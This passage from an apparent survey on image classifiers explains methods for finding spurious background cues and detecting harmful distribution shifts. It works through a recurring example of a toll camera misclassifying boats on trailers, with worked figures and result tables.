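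Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" but had almost no effect on a deep network. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

People had already spotted the tag, the best-known result, in individual heatmaps, so the evidence that sorting adds something comes from a second result. The deep network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Nobody noticed this when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, but SpRAy separated the aeroplane heatmaps into distinct groups. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

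SpRAy works best when a cue keeps appearing in the same place. The horse tag probably formed two groups because it fell in different parts of the shrunken heatmaps for upright and wide pictures. A logo in a random position would be harder to isolate. SpRAy could also miss a cue that is present in nearly every picture. If a classifier relies on water in almost all its boat pictures, they may form one large, unremarkable group, and someone would have to notice the water by looking at the heatmaps.

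### Removing patches from a vision transformer

LIME's grey patches can cause errors. A classifier may never have seen flat grey areas in training, so its answer may change because of the grey and not because something is missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by removing patches without replacing them, which works because a vision transformer can process an image with fewer patches than usual.

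Their method removes one patch at a time. If $\hat{y}$ is the probability of the correct class for the full image and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ is the probability without patch $k$, the influence of that patch is

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Given a box around the object, Kang and colleagues compare the most influential patch outside the box with the most influential patch inside it:

$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \text{ outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k \text{ inside}} \Delta_k}$$

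A ratio above 1 means that some patch of background matters more than any patch of the object. A companion score, A-TSI, uses averages instead of maximums.

They applied both scores to three versions of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet's validation pictures, after discarding 11,221 in which the box covered more than 160 of the 196 patches. On the 26,317 remaining pictures that all three models got right, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the version trained only with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. DINO and MAE first learned from unlabelled images. How a network is trained can therefore affect how much it relies on the background, even when the architecture stays the same. The researchers also used high scores to find pictures in which the models relied on watermarks.

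Many high scores had more ordinary causes. Among correctly classified pictures, the classes with the highest average M-TSI were space bar, ping-pong ball and puck. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring pictures and found boxes around the wrong thing, classes that look almost the same, and objects that sometimes cover only one patch. Small objects also raise the score by chance. If an object covers 20 of the 196 patches and influence is spread at random, the most influential patch will be outside the box about 90% of the time.

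A more serious problem for water and sky is that the method removes only one patch at a time. Suppose 80 patches show water and any ten of them would be enough for the network to classify the image as a boat. Removing one leaves 79, so its measured influence is close to zero even if the network relies entirely on water. The method is therefore better suited to compact cues such as watermarks. On mammograms, it marked tissue outside the breast in some images, but the researchers give only selected examples.

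### Whether heatmaps reveal an unsuspected cue

The student experiment with LIME suggests that heatmaps help people discover cues. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a more demanding test of whether explanations help someone who has no particular cue in mind.

The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class in each training set. To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images the network had placed in other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the class with the cue. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

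The heatmaps marked the tag when it was in the picture and the researchers generated the heatmap for the class linked to it. They worked less well for the blurred background. On pictures without the cue, they could not reliably distinguish a network that had learned to use the cue from a normal one. A normal network's heatmap could also wrongly suggest that it relied on the tag.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned only one of two groups that some cues might mislead the classifier. Participants saw a heatmap, a ranking of influential training images, scores for how much named concepts such as "stripes" affected the answer, or no explanation. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect the problem. Among those who were warned, only the concept scores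 helped, and only when the cue was visible.

The students may have done better because their ten pictures included two revealing mistakes and the questions drew their attention to how the algorithm worked. The participants in the later study instead judged whether a classifier was ready for use, which is closer to a developer's task. However, the comparison on pictures without the cue is harder than a developer's task needs to be. A classifier learns its cue from the training pictures, so if a developer makes heatmaps for all of them, the cue will appear in some, as happened with the horse tag.

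But a heatmap may highlight a tag only because the tag is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in one training set, to half of each in a second, and to none in a third. They trained convolutional networks on each set and tested them on all three kinds of picture. The table gives the AUC.

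| Watermark in the training pictures | Tested with it mostly on dogs | Tested with it equally often on both | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Equally often on both | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the top row used the watermark, since their AUC fell when it no longer predicted "dog". A good heatmap should therefore give the watermark much more credit for these networks than for those in the middle row. Clark and colleagues tried five heatmap methods, including two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and measured the average credit per pixel in the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. This ratio was typically about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, regardless of the network's training set.

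The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two training sets, whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2% to 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network.

The researchers also reversed the pictures' brightness coding, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The pictures looked the same, and the networks trained on them performed about as well as before. But two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less credit when the watermark was there than when it wasn't, and a third did so for the first two training sets. These methods seem to assign much of the credit according to the pixels' brightness values.

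One good reply is that Clark and colleagues discarded the sign of the credit, so evidence for "dog" and evidence against it counted alike. Another is that the watermark affected even the networks trained without it, whose AUC fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the test pictures carried it, so some credit for the watermark is justified for them too. Neither reply explains why reversing the brightness values changed the results so much.

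Another reply is that the study covers one type of network and five methods with their standard settings, and that those methods don't include LIME or patch removal. Other researchers have proposed tuning the settings, but Clark and colleagues object that this requires marking the correct regions in advance, which isn't possible for an unknown cue. They also concede that what a network has learned has some influence on the results. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more credit when it had predicted the class. In a second experiment, on the brightness of animal and vehicle pictures, one method's results matched fairly well with what the networks had learned.

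The horse tag finding holds up against the criticism because the evidence includes cutting the tag out and pasting it onto a picture of a car. A bright tag in a heatmap alone would have been weak evidence that the classifier relied on it. If a heatmap highlights a cue that the classifier doesn't use, a developer loses only the time needed to check it. Missing a cue that the classifier does use is worse, and an inconspicuous one, such as a slight blur, may never stand out in a heatmap.

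### Inspecting the network's features

A developer can look at the features that a network computes in its second-to-last layer instead of explaining pictures one by one. Feature $j$ contributes $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$, its weight times its value in picture $x$, to the last layer's weighted sum for class $k$.

Salient ImageNet, the project in which people identified water features for "catamaran" and "yawl", averages these contributions over the training pictures that the network assigns to a class. For each of the five features with the highest averages, it shows people the pictures that activate the feature most strongly, with heatmaps. Five people then vote on whether the feature responds mainly to the object or to something else. The project found 630 features that respond mainly to something other than the object, in 357 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

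Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that the top five features often respond to nearly the same pictures, so a less common cue can go unnoticed. They add that a feature that responds to the background isn't necessarily harmful, and they call a cue harmful only if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent.

Their own method, neural PCA, looks for what varies among the training pictures of a class. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the combinations of numbers that vary most in a dataset. Write $\psi_k(x)$ for the list of all the contributions $w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$, and $\bar\psi_k$ for its average over the class. If $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the directions that PCA finds, the score of class $k$ is

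$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l \rangle\,\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\; v_l \rangle$$

where $\langle \cdot,\cdot \rangle$ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Each $\alpha_l(x)$ is the amount that one direction adds to the score.

For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, the method starts from a plain grey image and adjusts its pixels to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. It then keeps the ten directions whose generated images the network most confidently assigns to the class. This works only with a network trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to its input, because the images generated with an ordinary network would be meaningless noise.

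A person then looks at each generated image, the five training pictures with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heatmaps. They mark the direction as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the object, the five pictures consistently contain that thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlight areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained. One was a bird feeder, visible in 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds.

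Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed their findings on real photographs. They ranked the nine million pictures in OpenImages by $\alpha_l$ and searched the top of the list for pictures that showed the cue without the object. They kept those that their own network and three ordinary classifiers all assigned to the object's class. All four classifiers labelled some feeders without birds "hummingbird", some graffiti "freight car" and some eucalyptus "koala". Even a picture of bees on a feeder was labelled "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The agreement of the four classifiers suggests that the problem came from the training pictures, which all four shared.

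The researchers also assembled a test called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 cue-only pictures for each of 100 features. They used AUC to measure how well a classifier's probability for a class separates real examples of the class from these pictures. A classifier that ignored the cue would score 1. A ConvNeXt-L network trained only on ImageNet scored 0.803 on average. A version first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, scored 0.910. Some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, are classes in the larger collection, which may explain part of the improvement.

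These scores are useful for comparing classifiers, but developers can't use them to estimate how often a cue will cause errors, because the researchers chose pictures that had already misled at least two of four classifiers. The test also covers only one kind of mistake, which is reporting an object that isn't there. For example, it can show that a classifier labels canal scenes without a gondola as "gondola", but not whether the classifier would miss a gondola in a museum. At the toll, confirming a water feature this way would show that an empty estuary can trigger "boat", but the developer would still have to test boats on trailers.

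Neural PCA may also miss the most common cues, because they vary little from picture to picture. A cue that is either present or absent, and appears in a share $p$ of the pictures, has a variance of $p(1-p)$. This is 0.13 for a feeder in 15% of the pictures but only 0.05 for water in 95% of them. Salient ImageNet ranks cues by average contribution, which tends to favor common cues over rarer ones, so a developer with enough time would benefit from using both.

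Once someone has marked a direction as spurious, the SpuFix method can stop it from raising the score without retraining the network. It subtracts $\alpha_l(x)$ from the score whenever that amount is positive. For the network used in the search, this raised the AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. For the ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet, the AUC rose only from 0.803 to 0.819.

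### Grouping and describing errors

An error slice is a set of images that share a describable property and that the classifier gets wrong unusually often. "Boats with a road behind them" would be a slice for the toll's classifier. Slice discovery requires labelled images and the classifier's predictions, but not access to the network's weights.

Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) represents each image as a list of numbers from a model like CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in the same space. It groups images that are close together in this space and have similar labels and predictions, so errors of the same kind tend to end up in the same group. It then describes each group with the closest phrase. In a benchmark of 1,235 cases with known slices (groups of images on which a classifier does poorly), Domino found 36%, more than earlier methods did.

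AdaVision, from 2023, is an interactive tool that searches beyond the developer's own test set. A user types a description such as "a boat on a road", and the program retrieves matching pictures from a huge web collection. The user marks the pictures that the classifier got wrong, and the program looks for more like them. When a topic is exhausted, a language model suggests new ones. The groups of pictures that users found this way had failure rates two to three times as high as those from automatic clustering. But somebody has to provide a starting point, so the results depend partly on the topics that the user and the language model supply.

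Newer methods rely more on language models. LADDER, published in 2025, compares the images that a classifier gets right with those it gets wrong. It then retrieves sentences that describe the difference, for example from captions or medical reports. A language model turns these sentences into hypotheses, such as "the classifier does worse when no water is visible". LADDER tests each hypothesis by splitting the images by that property and comparing the classifier's accuracy on the two groups. This test is valuable because a language model can easily produce a convincing but wrong explanation.

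When the list of possible error types is fixed, the sorting can be fully automatic. Peychev, Müller and colleagues sorted the errors of 962 models this way in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*. They attribute an error to a spurious correlation only if the predicted class is not in the picture but often appears with a class that is, and if they have ruled out several less serious explanations. Such errors were more common for man-made objects than for animals and plants. The rule can catch errors where the model predicts an object that usually accompanies the real one, but it would not reveal a cue such as a dealer's logo, which has no class of its own.

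Problems with the labels or pictures also cause many apparent errors. Peychev and colleagues cite an earlier review in which experts examined 676 apparent mistakes by two leading ImageNet models. In 298 of them (44%), the model's answer was correct, the picture was ambiguous or the label was wrong. A slice may therefore be a group of badly labelled pictures.

Chance also produces false slices. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of all images wrong, and a program tries 1,000 descriptions unrelated to those errors, each matching 50 images. By luck alone, about 25 of the descriptions would have an error rate of at least 20%, twice the true rate. The remedy, as with a low-scoring cell in the class-by-setting table, is to test again on new pictures that match the slice's description.

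The main limitation of these methods is that they can only group errors that have occurred. The toll's test set had ten boats on a dry road by day and none on the road at night. At 40% accuracy, the classifier would get six of the ten wrong, which a program might not recognise as a group. Errors at night would not appear at all, because there were no pictures to test. Searching the web, as AdaVision does, can fill some of these gaps.

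### Confirming a suspicion

A heatmap, a feature or an error slice gives the developer a hypothesis about what the classifier uses, which a controlled change to the picture can test. To test the dealer's logo, the developer would paste it onto lorries and cut it out of boat pictures, then do the same with an unrelated patch of the same size to check for the effect of editing. If the answers change much more with the logo than with the patch, the classifier uses the logo. To test the water, the developer would swap the background, with the usual controls. If the swap has little effect, the developer can drop the suspicion, even if the water was bright in the heatmap.

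Error slices need this step as much as heatmaps do. Boats in snow might form a slice because the classifier uses the background, because snow hides part of the hull, or because owners cover their boats in winter. Any of these causes would produce the same slice, but only the first would make the classifier fail when the same uncovered boat appears on a snowy background.

Few developers seem to work this way. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 organisations, all with at least three years' experience. They gave each practitioner an invented case, a classifier that names rooms for blind people. It was trained on polished photographs from the web, but its users would take their own at home. The researchers had also planted misleading cues, such as a television in every living room.

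The practitioners mentioned almost no explanation tools other than heatmaps, and none used the tools researchers had developed for finding failures. Some used heatmaps to look for wrong cues, while others used them as a final check or to reassure clients. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." Only two of the most experienced practitioners warned that the classifier might be unreliable because the users' pictures differed from the web photographs.

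The sample is small and the tools have improved since 2023, but the most relevant finding is about habits more than tools. Only three of the 18 tested their suspicions directly, by finding or editing pictures to isolate the cue. Most of the others went straight to a fix, such as adding data or changing the model, and checked whether the results improved. That usually takes more work than editing a few pictures, and an improvement doesn't show that the suspicion was right.

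## Comparing training images with unlabelled images from the place of use

A pilot of the toll's camera might collect thousands of unlabelled pictures in a few weeks. The developer can use them to check whether the mix of images differs from the training set and whether a single picture is unusual, and perhaps to estimate how accurate the classifier will be. Each of these tasks needs its own tools. For example, a test that detects a change in the mix doesn't measure how much accuracy the classifier will lose.

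### Testing whether the mix has changed

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of images could plausibly have come from the same source. Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison, so the test usually uses a short list of numbers for each image, such as the features in a network's second-to-last layer.

One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the features of $m$ training images and $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$ those of $n$ images from the site. A function $k$ scores the similarity of any two images, and the estimate is

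$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x'_i, x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x'_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. If the sets have the same source, the result is close to zero. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use $k(x, \tilde{x}) = \exp(-\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert^2/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the median distance between the images. To see whether a result is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly pool the two sets, divide them at random and recalculate.

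For example, let the similarity $k$ be 1 for two boat pictures with the same background and 0 otherwise. If 95% of the boats in the training set and 10% of the boats at the toll are on water, the average similarity is 0.905 within the training set, 0.82 within the toll pictures and 0.14 between the two sets. The squared MMD is $0.905 + 0.82 - 2 \times 0.14 = 1.445$.

The developer can also train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, using half of each set for training and the rest for testing. If the sets have the same source and are equally large, this classifier should be right about half the time. On 200 test images, it would get 113 or more right by chance less than 5% of the time, so a score that high is evidence of a shift.

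*Distribution Shifts at Scale* applies a similar idea to satellite images. The method trains a logistic regression classifier on the internal features of a network that maps farm fields, using 500 images like the network's training data and 1,200 unlabelled images from elsewhere. Because the unlabelled images may include familiar scenes, the method first groups similar images and treats a group as unfamiliar if fewer than 10% of its images come from the 500 familiar ones.

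Whether a test detects a change depends on which features it uses and how it combines them. In the two-feature model, suppose boats and caravans are equally common and swap backgrounds. The distribution of each feature stays the same, since half the pictures still show water and half the objects are still boats. Testing each feature separately would therefore miss the change, even though the classifier now gets most pictures wrong. MMD on both features together could detect it, because boat-like objects now appear with tarmac.

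A more common problem is that the test detects a difference that doesn't matter. The toll's camera has its own height, lens and lighting, so a classifier trained to tell the two sets of images apart could probably identify the toll's pictures without using the boats, much as Zech and colleagues' network identified which hospital an X-ray came from. A developer who gets a positive result at the toll has learned little more than that the camera is different.

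### How many images the tests need

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating and enlarging images, removing images of one class, and making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. The table shows how often each method detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts, with the tests set to a 5% false alarm rate.

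| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on each class probability | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Set-comparison classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The method in the top row tests, for each class, whether the distribution of the probabilities assigned by the original classifier has changed. Because it runs several tests, it applies a stricter standard to each. The developer already has these probabilities, so the method also takes little extra computation. The set-comparison classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, presumably because it must learn the difference from half of them.

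The averages combine easy and hard cases. The top-row method detected large shifts 82% of the time with 100 images, but small ones only 54% of the time with 10,000. Detection also depends on the share of images that have changed. When a shift affected only 10% of the images, the method detected it 54% of the time with 1,000 images. Boats on trailers may make up much less than 10% of the toll's traffic, so a test on all vehicles could easily miss them.

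None of these simulated shifts changed the background, so the rates don't predict how well the tests would detect boats on trailers. Relying on the class probabilities is also risky because, if the classifier confidently labels these boats as lorries, its output looks much the same as if more lorries had passed. The test may correctly report a shift, but the developer could easily mistake it for an ordinary change in traffic.

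### Scores for single images

An out-of-distribution detector gives each image a score and flags it as unlike the training images if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the most likely class. Others use the strength of the network's activity or the distance between the image's features and those of the training images. At the toll, a person could check the flagged images before anyone is charged.

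These detectors can be used to find objects from classes the network never learned, such as an aeroplane on a lorry, or to find images that the classifier gets wrong. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) compared nine detectors on both tasks, using 13 networks trained on ImageNet. The new-class test used 31,807 pictures from 637 other classes, selected by hand because earlier collections included some of the training classes under other names or differed from ImageNet in style.

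The table gives the AUC for plain confidence and for the best of the eight other detectors in each test. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of familiar objects.

| Task | Plain confidence | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ordinary ImageNet pictures from new classes | 79.8% | 80.7% |
| Separate ImageNet-R pictures from new classes | 48.0% | 46.2% |
| Find errors among ordinary ImageNet pictures and new classes | 86.9% | 84.8% |
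| Find errors among ImageNet-R pictures and new classes | 76.1% | 71.7% |

In the second row, every detector scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The detectors tended to rate a drawing of a familiar object as more unusual than a photograph of a new object. For finding errors, plain confidence worked better than all eight alternatives, most of which are newer and more complicated.

Yang and colleagues also enlarged a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised the bird with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence for 95.3% of the new-class pictures. Three newer detectors ranked the enlarged ostrich above only 61% to 84% of those pictures, though they had ranked the original photograph above more than 99%. Several detectors also responded strongly to blurred images when the researchers applied them to untrained networks with random weights.

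Some detectors respond to changes other than a new class, such as enlargement or blur. They may not respond to a change of background, so they could miss a familiar object in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a boat on a trailer.

Kattakinda and Feizi ran a more direct check on FOCUS, their collection of images of familiar objects in unusual places. They used a detector based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together in a network's layers. They set the detector's threshold to pass 95% of ImageNet's validation images, then ran it on the FOCUS images.

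| Setting | Ships flagged as unusual | Ship pictures listed |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 61.8% | 1,606 |
| Grass | 63.5% | 105 |
| Street | 56.8% | 103 |

The detector flagged more than half the ships on water, their most ordinary setting. A threshold that produces 5% false alarms on ImageNet can evidently produce far more on ordinary pictures from another source. The share flagged was 1.7 points higher on grass than on water, and 5 points lower on streets. Few pictures show ships on grass or streets, so each of those two rates has a margin of error of more than 9 points, and the differences could be due to chance. Many pictures also show more than one setting, which makes a real difference harder to find.

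Kattakinda and Feizi included this check to justify their choice of uncommon settings, and they say that the settings with higher rates were generally the ones they had marked as uncommon. The evidence for ships is weak because the dataset lists only five indoor pictures. The rate indoors was 90%, which is impossible with five pictures, so the two published tables apparently don't describe exactly the same images.

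The share of images flagged depended much more on the class of object than on the setting. The detector flagged 26% to 33% of dogs and 86% to 93% of planes, depending on the location. If a detector behaved like this at the toll, staff would have to inspect most of the boats and would still miss about two in five of the boats on the road. The detector could be more useful for finding broken images, such as those from a dirty lens, but the developer would have to test that too.

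### Estimating accuracy from confidence or agreement

If a classifier's probabilities are reliable, its average confidence is a good estimate of its accuracy. If it labels 1,000 pictures with 90% confidence each, about 900 of the labels should be right. Developers can adjust the probabilities to make this true on held-out images from the training source, but it may not hold for images from the toll.

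In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a classifier's accuracy at a new site from unlabelled images. The developer first sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those images. If the accuracy is 96%, the threshold is the confidence that 96% of the images exceed. The estimated accuracy at the new site is the share of its images above the same threshold.

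The developer can also estimate the error rate on the unlabelled pictures by measuring how often two networks disagree about them. Both networks train on the same images but start from different random weights. The method can work when the networks make different mistakes.

Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracy on many datasets. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of three methods after adjusting the probabilities using held-out images. The ATC column uses a version that measures confidence across all classes instead of only the most likely one. The last row is from a test where the classes stayed the same but the kinds of object within them were new.

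| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected and artistic versions of ImageNet pictures | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite pictures from WILDS | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| New kinds of man-made object | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row, but an average error of 18 points makes the estimate nearly useless for deciding whether to install a classifier. The smaller errors are also averages over whole test sets, so they don't show how well ATC estimates accuracy on a rare group.

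All three methods would greatly overestimate accuracy in the following invented case. At the toll, the classifier recognises 40% of boats on trailers and labels the other 60% as lorries, with 95% confidence in every answer. Its true accuracy is 40%, but average confidence gives an estimate of 95%. If ATC's threshold is 90%, every picture scores above it and the estimate is 100%. Agreement also gives 100% if a second network has learned the same background cue and gives the same answers.

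Classifiers do share mistakes of this kind. Four classifiers answered "hummingbird" for Neuhaus and colleagues' pictures of empty bird feeders, so comparing any two of them on those pictures would have given an estimated error rate of zero.

### When the estimates work despite a background cue

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC can remain accurate when a spurious correlation changes, provided the object feature always points to the right class and has a particular distribution. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that a boat's object feature is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2, and a caravan's anywhere from −1.2 to −0.2. Water adds 0.8 to the score, tarmac subtracts 0.8, and the classifier answers "boat" if the result is positive.

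Boats on water score between 1.0 and 2.0, so the classifier gets them all right. Boats on trailers score between −0.6 and 0.4, and only the 40% with positive scores are right. Confidence increases with distance from zero. If ATC sets its threshold at a distance of 0.3, no boats on water fall below it, but 60% of boats on trailers do. Half of those are classified correctly, but an equal number of boats on trailers above the threshold are misclassified, so the share below the threshold still matches the error rate.

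The estimated error rate therefore matches the true one for any mix of backgrounds. Both are 3% when 5% of boats are on trailers, and 54% when 90% are. In Garg and colleagues' simulation, ATC also tracked the true accuracy as the correlation changed, while the other estimates did not. But they warn that ATC can overestimate accuracy if object features vary less at the new site.

ATC does much worse on the two-feature model from earlier, which has normally distributed noise in both features. When boats and caravans swap backgrounds, the classifier's accuracy falls to 9.0%, but its average confidence is still 94.8%. ATC, with its threshold set on the training distribution, estimates the accuracy at 93.8%. The classifier makes most of its mistakes with high confidence because the heavily weighted background feature points clearly to the wrong class.

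The estimate's reliability depends on whether there is a background cue, as there is in both examples, and on how confident the classifier is when that cue misleads it. Unlabelled images don't reveal the latter.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

A better formula could not remove this limitation. Garg and colleagues prove that a method that works for every classifier can calculate accuracy at a new site only if the labelled training data, the unlabelled site images and the assumptions about the shift together determine how likely each label is for each site image.

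Suppose a classifier labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water and "caravan" otherwise. In training, boats and caravans are equally common, and water appears with 90% of boats and 30% of caravans. The classifier is therefore 80% accurate on the training images, 60% of which show water. At a new site, 84% of images show water. At least three changes could explain the increase.

| What changed | Accuracy at the new site |
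|---|---|
| Boats rose to 90% of vehicles, and each class appears with water as often as before | 88% |
| More pictures show water, but a picture with water is as likely to show a boat as before | 77% |
| Boats and caravans are still equally common, but water now appears with 70% of boats and 98% of caravans | 36% |

The top row is label shift, the middle row is covariate shift, and the bottom row is the kind of change in $P(Z \mid Y)$ that makes background cues harmful. If the data include only whether water is present, the unlabelled images are identical in all three cases, so no method can tell which case applies. Real pictures contain more information, because a person can recognise the boats, but using it amounts to labelling the images or trusting another classifier to label them.

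*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) uses simulated data to show a related problem with pairs of shifts that produce exactly the same distribution of inputs. A predictor does better under one shift if it keeps using a certain input, but does better without that input when the other shift is large. A method that used unlabelled data to decide whether to keep the input made each choice as often under one shift as under the other, so its error fell between that of always using the input and that of always ignoring it.

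The straight-line relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift doesn't solve the problem either, because fitting the line for a new kind of site requires labelled images from that kind of site.

### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A shift is harmful if it lowers the classifier's accuracy by more than the developer will accept, and many shifts are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, but it didn't harm the classifier. A much more obvious shift in another collection, where the training images showed objects from one side and the test images from the other, was also harmless.

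Newer methods try to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. Detectron, from 2023, looks for classifiers that agree with the original on the training images but disagree with it on the new ones. If such classifiers are easy to find, the training images don't determine how to classify the new ones. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) reports that Detectron needs little tuning and outperforms its competitors when there are fewer than 100 samples.

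Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M, which doesn't need the training images after installation. It trains a last layer with a range of plausible outputs instead of a single one, and then works in three steps:

1. Draw many alternative sets of labels for a batch of images from that range.
2. Find the set that disagrees most often with the classifier's usual answers, and record how often it disagrees.
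3. Raise an alarm if this rate is higher than in 90% of batches drawn from held-out training-source images.

The table shows how often three methods raised an alarm on two sets of images where the classifier had lost accuracy. The limit on false alarms was 10%.

| Method | New copy of CIFAR-10, 10 images | Same, 50 images | Tissue slides from other hospitals, 10 images | Same, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
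| Tests on class probabilities | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Detectron | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

Both disagreement methods needed far fewer images than the ordinary shift test. D3M also raised few alarms on hospital records from later years, where the classifier's accuracy had barely changed. But its results varied a lot between runs, especially on a small heart disease dataset.

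These results are promising, but none of the four datasets in the study isolates a change in the link between background and class. The method's guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift. No published study appears to test D3M or Detectron on a shift like boats moving from water to trailers.

The method may both miss errors and raise false alarms. If all the alternative classifiers rely on water, they will agree on the same wrong labels and the method will raise no alarm. If the original classifier correctly relies on the hull, an alternative that relies on water may disagree with it on every boat on a trailer, which would raise an alarm even though the original was right. Disagreement shows that the training images allow more than one answer, but it doesn't show which answer is correct.

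*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two further approaches. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong, then watch for a rise in the predicted errors. Prinster and colleagues (2025) use a running statistical test that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for more serious ones. At the toll, an error predictor trained on held-out pictures that include only ten boats on trailers would have little chance to learn that the classifier fails on them.

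Retraining a classifier on its own labels for the new images can make it worse. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that spurious correlations can make those labels wrong, and that training then spreads the errors. At the toll, the classifier would learn from boats it had labelled "lorry".

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) suggest reproducing an observed shift in labelled data to measure its effect on accuracy. They distinguish real changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, because either can produce the same visible shift. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved the estimates. A developer at the toll might darken labelled pictures to imitate a dirty lens, or change the proportion of boats on trailers,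 and compare the results. But the developer would need to know what happened at the toll to decide which change to imitate.

### Choosing which images to label

The set-comparison classifier can help choose which images to label, even when its overall result is unsurprising. Rabanser and colleagues rank the new images by how confidently it assigns them to the new site, then label the highest-ranked ones and check the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this approximated the true accuracy well with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images.

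This procedure won't always find the right pictures. If the strongest difference is that the toll's camera works at night, the top of the list may be dark pictures of ordinary lorries. The developer should look at the ranking before labelling hundreds of images. They could also crop out or standardise features such as a camera's date stamp, then run the comparison again.

The top of the list is also not a fair sample of the traffic. Suppose the pilot has 10,000 pictures and the developer labels 139 at random from the 1,000 that look most specific to the site and another 139 from the remaining 9,000. If the classifier gets 40% of the first sample right and 96% of the second, its estimated accuracy at the toll is

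$$0.10 \times 40\% + 0.90 \times 96\% = 90.4\%$$

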